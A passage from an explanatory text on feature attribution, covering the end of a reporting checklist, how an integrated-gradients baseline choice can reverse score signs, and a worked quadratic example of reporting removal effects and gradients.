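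| The evidence | 8. Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised<br>9. At least one test of faithfulness and one of stability<br>10. Known ways the method can fail in this setting |

The first five items cover many of the causes of sign disagreement, and the baseline is especially important. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline could reverse the signs of most features' scores. They consider this a failure only if a study doesn't report its baseline or presents one baseline's scores as the only correct ones.

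The checklist is a proposal that no research community has adopted as a standard. To make signs easy to interpret, it would also need to include the order of subtraction, what happens to the other weights after a removal, and the decision the score is meant to support. For the quadratic, a short report could list the output as F, the baseline as 0, and the scores as "with minus without", with nothing else changing. It would then give the removal effect of −0.2 and the gradient of +0.8 at w = 1, and the location of the lowest output, w = 0.6.
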